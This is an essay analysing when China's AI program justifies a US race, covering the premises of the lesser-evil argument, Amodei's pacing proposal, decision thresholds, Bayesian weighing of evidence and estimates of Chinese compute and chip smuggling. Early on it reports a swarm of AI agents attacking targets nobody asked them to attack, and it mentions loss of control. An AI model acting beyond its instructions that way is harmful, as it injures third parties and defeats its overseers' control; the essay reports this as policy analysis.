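# When Does a Rival's AI Program Stop Justifying a Race? The Evidence and the Standard of Proof

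## The case for racing and the part the rival plays in it

Frontier AI is the most capable AI of its day, and frontier developers are the companies trying to build the next generation. In late 2026, American companies lead this work, followed by Chinese companies. Several of the people who run the American companies think their work is dangerous. A developer could lose control of an advanced system, or someone could use one to make a biological weapon or launch a large-scale attack on computer networks. One reason these executives give for continuing to build advanced AI is that somebody worse would otherwise build it first.

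That reason depends on a claim about the rival, which may be true this year and false the next. Washington and Beijing both have reason to ask what would show that the claim had become false, since each can cite the other's program to justify its own speed.

### The argument in four premises

In this debate, racing means developing frontier AI faster, and with less safety margin, than one would without a close rival. A company that would move just as fast without one has other reasons for its speed, so the rival does not excuse it. The usual defence of racing is a lesser-evil justification, which holds that one may impose a serious risk on other people when doing so prevents something worse. The full argument is as follows.

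1. Racing adds to the risk of a catastrophe.
2. If the racing side slowed down, a rival would probably reach the feared capability first.
3. It would be worse for the rival to get there first than for the racing side to do so.
4. Racing makes the worse outcome less likely, by enough to be worth the added risk.

If all four premises hold, racing is permissible although it is dangerous. Premise 1 is why racing needs a justification, but politicians tend to leave it out. They usually assert premise 3. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calling Chinese global dominance the single greatest risk of AI. Democrats have made similar remarks.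 According to Lawfare, Senator Chuck Schumer warned that if America fell behind China on AI, it would fall behind everywhere. These are all claims about what would follow if China won. Whether they are true would not change if every Chinese laboratory closed tomorrow, so they cannot justify racing without the further premise that China might win.

Premise 2, the rival premise, supplies the addition. A rival that satisfies it is a live threat. The premise is a factual claim about engineers, chips and officials in another country, all of which can change while the other premises stay the same. If it stopped being true, the permission to race would lapse, even if a Chinese victory would still be as bad and racing still as risky as before. Similarly, the permission to strike an assailant lapses once he has dropped the knife and walked off, even if people were right to see him as a threat earlier.

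### Slowing by as much as the lead

The most exact current statement of the argument for racing comes from Dario Amodei, who wants to slow down. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, because AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors and because a swarm of AI agents had that summer carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought slowing down would greatly reduce the danger if it delayed critical levels of capability by even a year or two. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

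Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), as Bauschard in *The Race to What?* (2026) and Kumari in *AI slow down* (2026) both report. The lead is the time the rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. If American companies slow by more than that, in his view, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He expects those projects to risk the loss of control that American companies are working to prevent. If they avoid it, he expects them to put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily.

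Under this rule, American companies can slow down only for as long as their lead lasts, and the lead looks shorter than the year or two Amodei wants. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, puts American systems "at least several months" ahead and urges the government to tighten export controls until the lead is 12 to 24 months, which is almost exactly the slowdown Amodei hopes for. If Washington believes China is six months behind when it is actually twelve months behind, American companies give up half a year they could have spent making their systems safer.

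Amodei's rule also assumes that the leader's delay would not slow the rival. Suppose the leader has a lead of *L* months and delays by *d* months, and the rival loses *s* months because it has less to learn from the leader. The rival gets there first only if *d* is greater than *L* + *s*. Amodei's rule treats *s* as zero. ChinaTalk's analysis implies that *s* is well above zero, because Chinese laboratories gain from running close behind. They reuse methods that American companies have already proved, and they practise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Without such help, by ChinaTalk's estimate, China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies limited their own computing or their use of AI to automate research, ChinaTalk expects that they would give up part of the lead and probably keep the rest. Nobody has observed a deliberate slowdown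 of that kind, so this is a forecast built on other forecasts. It does, however, address the rival premise, which concerns what the rival would do if the leader slowed. The rival's present speed is an imperfect guide to that, because the rival reaches it with the leader's help.

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for AI would very likely fall within those years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A rival that catches up only after that period does not count as a threat in this argument.

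Amodei restated his position at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He would have the United States pause AI research first and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and the CCP seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Both men make racing conditional on the rival, but they disagree about what to do while the rival's intentions are unclear.

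### Why a Chinese lead would be worse, and whether racing prevents it

Anthropic's first argument for premise 3 is that authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and it expects powerful AI to remove that need. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications. Its military argument is that a state controlling a new model could deploy it within weeks. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together. If a Chinese laboratory had been first to build something like it, Anthropic argues, the CCP could have used it first against American infrastructure. Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results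 as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and its paper advocates policies that would hurt them. The evidence on surveillance does not depend on Anthropic's claims, but any conclusion drawn from it about what the CCP would do with far stronger systems is a prediction.

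The two scenarios that give the paper its title also change what the argument assumes about the rival. In the good scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the bad one, Chinese models are still a few months behind, and the harm comes from their being so close. China puts its models to use faster, sells them more cheaply abroad and equips its hackers with them, while companies on both sides feel pressure to skip safety work. An argument for racing based on this outcome assumes that the rival can stay close, rather than that it can arrive first. That premise is much easier to satisfy, because a rival with no ability to win could still stay close. Anyone who cites China as a reason to race should say which premise they mean.

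Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, disputes premise 4 of the argument. He accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, and he wants it to keep enough capability to deter and defend, but he doubts that pressing for an overwhelming lead makes anyone safer. He argues that a better model is not enough to produce a fleet of drones. That also takes factories, minerals, energy and trained people, and the country with the best model may not have the most of these. An American lead that looked decisive could also provoke China. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. And if AI does become strong enough to outweigh every other source of national power, he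 sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

This argument is stronger against a commanding lead than against a modest lead, which Bauschard himself supports. It also doesn't depend on the rival premise. If he is right, racing can be a mistake even while the rival is still a threat, but anyone who wants to race must show that the rival is still a threat even if he is wrong.

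### Behind, held back, stalled, restrained

People who say that China is "not really in the race" may mean any of four things, most of which have to do with chips. To train a model, a developer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, through a vast number of calculations that specialised chips perform in parallel. According to Anthropic, most past gains in capability came from using more of this computing power, or compute. A shortage of chips limits training, and it also limits developers' ability to serve customers and run the experiments in which they find better methods. Because chips differ in power, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, so a chip with half that capacity counts as 0.5.

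Chips are an input to an AI program, and the output that outsiders can examine most easily is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users can also adapt such a model to particular tasks, as The Korea Times' *US Treasury's Bessent to discuss AI, rare earths with China's He* (2026) explains, and remove its safeguards. Chinese companies have released many of their models this way, although Anthropic sees them starting to keep the best ones to themselves.

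A rival is **behind** if it has not yet reached the leader's present capability. China is behind on every estimate given above. This does not refute the rival premise, because a follower six months back that keeps its speed will pass a leader who stops for a year. The size of the gap determines how long the leader can delay without being passed, but how large a lead is enough is a separate dispute.

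A rival is **held back** when outside measures slow it and it would probably speed up if they ended. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Chinese companies, especially start-ups, have less compute than their American competitors because of US export controls, weaker domestic chips and scarcer capital. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant *controllable* factor that could let the CCP close the gap. At best, export controls suspend the rival premise for as long as they work, and Anthropic describes smuggled chips, rented data centres in Southeast Asia and distillation as ways around them. The controls also give the racing side some influence over the rival's speed. A government that relaxed them and then cited the rival's faster progress as a reason to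 race would have helped cause that progress.

A **stalled** rival cannot make frontier progress at a threatening rate, whatever it wants and whatever other countries permit. An example would be a state whose laboratories had advanced only by copying a foreign leader's models, until the leader cut off access. If the state has no researchers able to go on alone and no money for chips, lifting every export control would change nothing. That state is not a live threat, and the rival premise is false of it until its circumstances change. Anthropic comes close to describing China this way when it writes that Chinese laboratories lack the domestic compute to compete and the revenue to pay for it. But it also credits them with world-class talent, cheap energy and plenty of data, and warns that looser controls would let them catch up, which fits a rival that is held back rather than stalled.

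A **restrained** rival could continue at the frontier but chooses not to. The nearest example is the American company Anthropic. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining of its next model, the first large stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported. An analyst in Beijing would have to count that as restraint, but only by one company and for a matter of weeks. Restraint removes the rival premise only if it covers every developer on the rival's side that could reach the feared capability, and only for as long as the choice lasts. A government can reverse that choice in an afternoon, whereas rebuilding a chip supply may take years.

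The premise of the case for racing fails if the rival cannot continue or chooses not to, but the two conditions require quite different evidence. A count of chips helps show whether a rival can continue. It reveals little about whether the rival wants to, and observers disagree over whether China's leaders are seeking human-level AI at all. If Washington mistook a China held back by controls for one that had chosen restraint, it might drop those controls.

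### What is true and what one has reason to believe

The discussion so far has concerned what is true of the rival, but governments and companies have to act on what they can find out. The philosopher Derek Parfit drew this distinction in *On What Matters* (2011), which describes several senses in which an act can be right or wrong. An act is justified in the fact-relative sense if it would be justified for someone who knew all the relevant facts. It is justified in the evidence-relative sense if it would be right supposing the facts were what the available evidence gives the person decisive reason to believe.

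Racing can be justified in the evidence-relative sense but not the fact-relative one, or the reverse. If a rival has secretly abandoned its program, but satellite images, intercepted messages and defectors all indicate that it is racing, then racing against it is unjustified given the facts but may be justified given the evidence. If the rival really is racing, but the leader has no good evidence of this and races on a hunch, then the leader has imposed a grave risk on everyone without adequate reason, even though the hunch is correct.

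A decision-maker can be held only to the evidence-relative standard, because nobody can act on facts that are out of reach. If two officials have the same evidence and reason equally well, but one turns out to be wrong about the rival, the difference between them is luck. The standard is still demanding, and sincere conviction does not meet it. An official who believes in a Chinese sprint because the belief is convenient is justified only in Parfit's third, belief-relative sense, which depends on what a person happens to think. Nor can a government protect its justification by declining to look, because evidence it could have gathered with modest effort counts against it. Even a sound justification may fail within months as new evidence comes in. How probable the threat must be to justify the risk is a further question, and it depends on the stakes.

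The same standard applies to Beijing. Chinese officials have heard President Trump reject a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari reports. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described even Amodei's proposal to slow down as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out. From this evidence, a Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that the United States is a live threat. Two governments could therefore each be willing to slow down if the other would, yet have good evidence that the other would not. Each would then be justified in racing on the evidence it had, but only because it did not know that the other was willing to slow down too.

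## How sure one must be before slowing down

Neither Washington nor Beijing can be certain about the other's program, so each could make one of two errors. It could slow down while the threat is still real, and the rival may then reach the feared capability first. Or it could keep racing after the threat has ended, which exposes everyone to the risk of catastrophe for no benefit. Everyone will notice the first error if the rival wins. The second may never be discovered, because a needless race that ends safely looks much like a necessary one. Officials who worry about blame therefore have more reason to avoid the first error, whether or not it is worse.

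Changing how much evidence a government demands makes one error rarer and the other more common. If it slows down only on near-certain proof that the rival has stopped, it will seldom slow down while the rival is still racing, but it will often keep racing after the rival has stopped. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes the same trade-off in laboratory studies of dioxins, a group of widespread pollutants. Researchers compare cancer rates in dosed and undosed animals and must decide how large a difference counts as an effect. With a stricter standard, they blame a harmless chemical less often but clear a harmful one more often. Changing the standard can't lower both error rates, but a better test can, such as one with more animals.

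### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had required themselves to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever put the question to themselves in those terms.

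The main objection came from Jeffrey (1956). *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* argues that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and that other people can then decide what to do. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. That probability may be high enough to justify inoculating monkeys but not children, because the consequences of a mistake depend on how the vaccine is used. The hypothesis doesn't specify the use, so there is no single answer to whether scientists should accept it.

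Rudner had anticipated a version of this objection. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and so has made a value judgment. This reply is weaker than his main argument, since a person can have a degree of confidence in something without first accepting a hypothesis about that confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that they cannot communicate their findings without making value judgments.

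Most of this dispute does not matter for a decision about racing, because Jeffrey agrees that the costs of error determine when to act, and a government has to act. His division of labour is also useful here. Analysts estimate how probable it is that the threat is live, and officials decide how probable it must be to justify acting. Without that division, the stakes can influence the estimate. An official may reason that a Chinese victory would be so terrible that they must assume China is racing. The terrible outcome is a reason to act at a lower probability, but it does not raise the probability, and an official who uses it for both has counted it twice. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, raise a related worry about science in general, that once social values help to decide whether evidence is sufficient, they open the way to wishful thinking.

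The division is never complete, however. Douglas points out that researchers also risk error when they choose a method or classify doubtful data, and that the people who use the results never see those choices. An analyst who has to decide whether a half-finished Chinese data centre counts as computing capacity is making the same kind of choice, and the honest course is to give the estimate both with and without it.

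### The threshold

The probability at which racing stops being justified follows from five quantities:

- *q* is the probability that the threat is live.
- *r* is the risk of catastrophe that racing adds.
- *C* is the cost of that catastrophe.
- *s*, which stood for months in the calculation about the lead, now stands for the amount by which racing lowers the chance of a rival victory when the threat is live.
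- *D* is the cost of a rival victory.

*C* and *D* can be in any unit, as long as it is the same one, because only their ratio affects the result.

Racing carries an expected loss of *rC* whether or not the threat still exists. Slowing down causes a loss only if the threat still exists, because it gives up the protection that racing would have provided, worth *sD*.

| | Threat live | Threat lapsed |
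|---|---|---|
| Race | *rC* | *rC* |
| Slow down | *sD* | 0 |

The usual rule, which *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* sets out for doctors, is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, meaning the cost of each outcome weighted by its probability. The expected cost of racing is *rC* and that of slowing down is *qsD*. Racing can therefore be justified only if *qsD* is greater than *rC*, or

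*q* > *rC* / (*sD*).

This is a minimum standard. Racing imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, so one may think its expected benefits should far exceed its expected harms before anyone is allowed to race.

Medicine has used thresholds of this kind for decades. *The threshold model revisited* explains the original model, by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a formula for legal proof that has the same structure.

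The numbers in the following cases are illustrations. Nobody has measured any of them.

| Illustration | *r* | *s* | *D* | Threshold for *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.05 | 0.4 | *C*/2 | 0.25 |
| Case 2 | 0.05 | 0.4 | *C*/5 | 0.625 |
| Case 3 | 0.01 | 0.4 | *C* | 0.025 |

Case 1 and Case 2 differ only in how bad a rival victory would be. Suppose one official accepts Case 1 and another accepts Case 2. They could agree on all the facts about China's chips and laboratories, and both put the chance of a live threat at 0.5, yet still disagree about whether to race. More intelligence about China would settle their disagreement only if it moved their estimate below 0.25 or above 0.625. If *D* were less than an eighth of *C*, with *r* and *s* as in those two cases, the threshold would be above 1, and racing would be wrong even against a rival that was certainly a threat.

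The estimate of *r* matters just as much. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that models two states deciding whether to race to superintelligence or pause, assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing none. With *r* at 0.15, the threshold in Case 1 rises from 0.25 to 0.75. The preprint bases the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave outcomes this severe at least a one-in-ten chance. But those figures cover the whole risk from the arrival of superintelligence, and *r* should include only the part that comes from hurrying.

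Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) argue that defenders of racing have underestimated its risks and overestimated its benefits, partly because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage over the loser. If they are right, *r* is higher and *D* is lower than those defenders suppose, both of which raise the threshold. They also think that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could limit the danger from a rival at much less risk. The formula compares racing only with slowing down, so a *q* above the threshold does not show that racing is the best choice available.

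### When the threshold is close to zero

In Case 3, racing remains permissible until the chance of a live threat falls below one in forty. As *D* grows, the threshold approaches zero, and eventually no evidence anyone could realistically collect would end the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found lagging behind a rival unacceptable. Jeffrey noticed the same pattern in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates argues that people should inquire even if knowledge may be out of reach, because knowledge would be worth so much. Jeffrey set its value at 1,000 as an example and found that inquiry was rational even if the chance that it could yield knowledge was only 0.001. He saw the same reasoning in Pascal's wager, the argument that one should live as a believer because the reward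 would be so great if God existed.

The formula has a problem with its inputs, but its arithmetic is sound. People insure their houses against fires they do not expect, and a country could reasonably guard against a one-in-forty chance of permanent subjugation.

*D* and *C* have to be measured on the same scale. If the catastrophe is human extinction, it would also destroy the racing side's freedom, and a *D* many times larger than *C* implies that life under the rival would be many times worse than everyone's death. Some people may believe this of a permanent tyranny, but they should have to defend it. If *D* is no larger than *C*, the threshold cannot fall below *r*/*s*, which is 0.125 with the risk figures of Case 1. Most of the drop from 0.25 to 0.025 in Case 3 comes from the lower value of *r*, which is a claim about how safe racing is, not about the rival.

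A very large *D* also gives more weight to even a small chance that racing helps the rival. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories gain from following close behind American ones, so a faster leader might bring a rival victory nearer, which would make *s* negative. Someone who takes a one-in-forty chance of a live threat seriously because the stakes are enormous has to take this possibility just as seriously, and it counts against racing.

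So a threshold close to zero is a defect in the case for racing, though not in the formula. The lesser-evil justification was supposed to depend on a fact about the rival. If no discovery about the rival could end the permission to race, the justification no longer depends on that fact and rests entirely on an estimate of *D* that nobody can check. Officials who hold such a view should say so openly, because evidence about Chinese laboratories will not settle an argument with them.

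### How evidence moves the probability

The evidence needed to change one's mind is easiest to see in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.8 that the threat is live means odds of 4 to 1, and 0.25 means odds of 1 to 3.

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which Kaplow (2024) describes as the strength of information in supporting one hypothesis over another. Here the ratio is the probability of the observation if the threat has lapsed, divided by its probability if the threat is live. By Bayes' rule, the new odds of a live threat are the old odds divided by this ratio. An official who starts with a 0.8 probability of a live threat, or odds of 4 to 1, and accepts the figures of Case 1 should stop racing once the odds fall below 1 to 3. That requires the evidence as a whole to be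 more than 12 times as probable if the threat has lapsed as if it is live. The required ratio is 2.4 in Case 2 and 156 in Case 3.

The ratio needed to reach 0.25 also depends on where one starts. It is 3 for someone who begins at 0.5 and 57 for someone who begins at 0.95. An official can therefore make a change of policy almost impossible by starting out nearly certain, so the starting figure needs as much support from evidence as any later one.

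Evidence can fit the hypothesis of a lapse perfectly and still be weak, because its strength depends on the ratio of how likely it is if the program has lapsed to how likely it is if the program continues. A rival's laboratories would be expected to publish nothing for three months if they had stopped, but such silence is also likely if they are working on something secret. If it is equally likely in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the silence should not change anyone's estimate of whether they have stopped.

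Suppose that analysts find two signs of a lapse, a low count of the rival's chips with a likelihood ratio of 4 and poor scores for its latest models with a ratio of 3. They can multiply the ratios, which would give the 12 that Case 1 requires, only if the two observations are independent given each hypothesis. This means that, once one knows whether the threat is live, the chip count gives no further information about the scores. The two are not independent in this way, because a developer with few chips will usually train weaker models. Anyone who knows about the shortage should therefore expect poor scores whether or not the program still poses a threat. Concealment would also link them, since a government that hid its best chips would probably hide the models it trained on them.

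The correct method is to multiply the first ratio by the ratio for the second observation given the first. If, once chips are known to be scarce, poor scores are only 1.5 times as probable when the threat has lapsed as when it is live, the combined ratio is 6 rather than 12. The probability of a live threat then falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which is still above the threshold of 0.25. Ten reports that all depend on the same estimate of chip smuggling may together provide little more evidence than one of them.

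In the long run, evidence can correct a bad initial estimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the probability of a false hypothesis will very probably approach zero as evidence accumulates. This is of little help to a government that has to decide within months, and it requires enough observations that distinguish between the hypotheses. A failed search for a hidden program is evidence that none exists only to the extent that the search would have found one.

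### Intermediate speeds and rivals that react

The formula compares only one fast pace with one slow pace. Suppose that in Case 1 a moderate pace would add a catastrophe risk of only 0.01 while lowering the chance of a rival victory by 0.3. Going from slow to moderate is then worthwhile if *q* is above about 0.07. Going from moderate to fast adds another 0.04 of risk and lowers the chance of a rival victory by only another 0.1, so it is worthwhile only if *q* is above 0.8. For an official who thinks the threat is 50% likely, the moderate pace is therefore best, but the original comparison would favor racing at full speed. This supports Lifland's view that a country forced to continue should go as slowly as it can without losing. Roussel and colleagues also leave out a middle option, but suggest adding one in which a state continues development with more attention to safety.

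The formula also assumes that only the racing side can cause the catastrophe. If the rival would take the same risks in its place, slowing down may not avoid them. In the extreme case, racing adds no risk while the threat is live, and the threshold becomes *rC*/(*sD* + *rC*). That lowers it from 0.25 to 0.2 in Case 1 and from 0.625 to about 0.38 in Case 2.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws a stronger conclusion. In his model, two states compete to deploy human-level AI first, and a failure ruins both, whichever deployed it. The expected loss from ruin is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when a state compares the two positions. Making the catastrophe worse therefore deters neither state, and both may deploy even when each expects to end up worse off. If a state also believes it is more careful than its rival, fear of catastrophe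 gives it a reason to hurry. Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories do less safety work supports racing in this way, although both sides can believe they are the more careful one.

But Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the opponent will accelerate by default, which means that *q* is close to 1. If there is a real chance that the rival has stopped, the catastrophe may happen only if the racing side causes it, so that side must include the harm in its calculation again. Tan's result therefore makes the evidence about the rival more important, because a state that wrongly assumes the rival is still racing will also wrongly ignore the size of the disaster it is risking.

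A rival may also speed up because the other side is racing, or slow down because the other side has slowed. Roussel and colleagues include this reaction in their model. Their formulas give two thresholds for equally capable states competing for a winner-take-all prize, at the low level of technological uncertainty used in their first example. If the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival races, catastrophe has to be about 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, each state does best by doing what the other does. Both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but either will race if it expects the other to. In this situation, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust, a government that races because it thinks *q* is high can make *q* high.

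The model assumes that each state chooses only once and that both know how bad a catastrophe would be. Real governments may not know that, and they can watch each other and change course.

### Waiting for better evidence

When the evidence is close to the threshold, the ability to reverse course favours slowing down. A government that slows for three months and then finds that the threat is real can speed up again, although it will have lost some of its lead and possibly some staff and momentum. It could not undo a catastrophe caused by racing. But a rival's victory may be just as permanent, so this argument holds only while the government would still have time to respond.

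How long the government should wait depends on how much the missing evidence is worth. With the figures from Case 1 and a *q* of 0.4, racing at once has an expected advantage over slowing down of 0.4 × 0.2*C* − 0.05*C*, or 0.03*C*. If the government could first learn for certain whether the threat was live, it would race only if it was, and the expected advantage would be 0.4 × (0.2*C* − 0.05*C*), or 0.06*C*. The evidence is therefore worth up to 0.03*C*, enough to double the advantage. Waiting for it would be better than racing at once as long as *s*, which starts at 0.4, stayed above 0.25. Real evidence is never so conclusive, so the acceptable delay is shorter.

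Evidence has this value only if it could change the decision. At a starting probability of 0.8, a single observation with a likelihood ratio of 3 lowers *q* to 0.57, and a government with a threshold of 0.25 would race either way. That observation is worth paying for only if, combined with others, it could bring *q* below 0.25. An intelligence budget is therefore best spent on observations that could move the estimate across the threshold and that do not merely repeat what the chip count has already shown.

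Economists who study irreversible investments usually find that uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. Tan accepts this for ordinary projects but argues that the fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting, and in his model staying behind does not protect a follower from the leader's mistakes. This reasoning again depends on the rival deploying regardless. If the rival may have stopped, waiting can reveal that there is no longer a race.

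More information can also do harm when two sides are competing. Roussel and colleagues cite an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely, because developers skimp on safety. They conjecture that a joint pause would be stable under more conditions if each side were less sure who was ahead. This is a reason to be careful about publishing exact estimates of the gap between two active programs, but not about publishing evidence that one of them has stopped, which would give the other side less reason to cut corners.

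## Counting the rival's chips and its access to more

A government that wants to know whether a rival can keep building frontier AI will usually start by counting the rival's chips, because they are expensive, come from a handful of factories and show up in company accounts. It needs to know both the stock, meaning the computing power the rival can use now, and the flow, meaning how much the rival adds over time. A rival with a large stock can keep training at its present scale for years without adding any chips, while one that has a small stock but is adding to it quickly may become a threat by next year.

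### How much computing China has

In the supply-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), Aqib Zakaria tried to count every chip that Chinese companies had bought, made, smuggled or rented. He estimated about 2.8 million H100 equivalents and was 90% confident the total was between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

| Source of computing | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
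| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimates the world total at about 20 million H100e. China would then have about 14% of that total, or between 9% and 24% using Zakaria's low and high estimates.

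Some rows of the table are much more reliable than others. The foreign companies that sell to China legally are publicly traded, so their filings show roughly what they shipped. Chinese chipmakers also report sales, and the largest, the telecommunications company Huawei, accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic row. There are no such records for smuggled and rented chips, which make up just over half of the total. Zakaria claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

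The H100e is also an imperfect unit, because it measures only a chip's peak calculations per second and leaves out its memory, its software and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. China bought about 1.5 million H20 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. They count as only 224,000 H100e, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference, which means running a finished model for its users. The unit can also overstate the usefulness of Huawei's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the network that links them has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, which matters most in training. Zakaria also made no deduction for burned-out chips. His total therefore probably overstates what China can use to train a frontier model, and may understate how many users it can serve.

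Nick Corvino, in the demand-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated China's computing needs from what its AI systems do. He calculated that its chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and surveillance would fully occupy about 237,000 H100e. If chips in service are active 55% of the time, that work requires about 431,000 H100e. For training, he started with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and added 50% because he suspects Chinese laboratories of underreporting. He then extended the figure to twenty developers, and to video, image and driving models. This gave 298 million H100e-hours a year, which a dedicated pool of 128,000 H100e could supply. Adding the two estimates, China needs at least 558,000 H100e for the AI work that outsiders can see.

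To estimate the whole stock from this floor, Corvino assumed that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any given moment, since many are in transit, waiting for a data centre or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's total. Assuming 10% would have given 5.6 million, and 30% would have given 1.9 million.

The match between the two estimates deserves little weight, although the analysts did not compare notes until they had finished and ChinaTalk treats it as a sign that they may be on the right track. Corvino took his 20% from conversations and common practice, and the rates he considered plausible could have produced almost any figure in Zakaria's range. He also seems to allow for idle chips twice, because his floor already includes chips that are waiting for work. Applying the 20% only to chips at work lowers the total to about 1.4 million.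 The floor is more useful than the total, because anyone who claims that China has only 200,000 H100e has to explain how it runs its existing services.

Chinese officials measure computing in petaflops, each a thousand trillion calculations per second. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article quoted a government speech that put China's AI computing at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. Converting that to H100e depends on the precision of the calculations, because a chip does more of them per second when the numbers are shorter. An H100 manages roughly one petaflop with 16-bit numbers and two with 8-bit numbers, so the official figure would equal about 1.6 million H100e at 16 bits or 0.8 million at 8 bits. The reader did not specify which applies. A national total presumably leaves out chips rented abroad, so it should be compared with the other three rows of the table, which add up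 to 1.8 million. If the speech used 16-bit numbers, the official figure is close to Zakaria's. This mildly supports his count, though the Chinese government has its own reasons to want a particular number believed.

### How many chips were smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate of smuggling, starts from indictments and press investigations. Together, these allege that nearly 300,000 H100e had been diverted or were unaccounted for by the end of 2025. Nine-tenths of that comes from two cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting Nvidia chips worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e. Press reports suggest that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found at its sites, which would be another 111,000 H100e. Most of the allegations remain unproven, and some of the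 chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro indictment, the only servers explicitly said to have reached China are worth $510 million.

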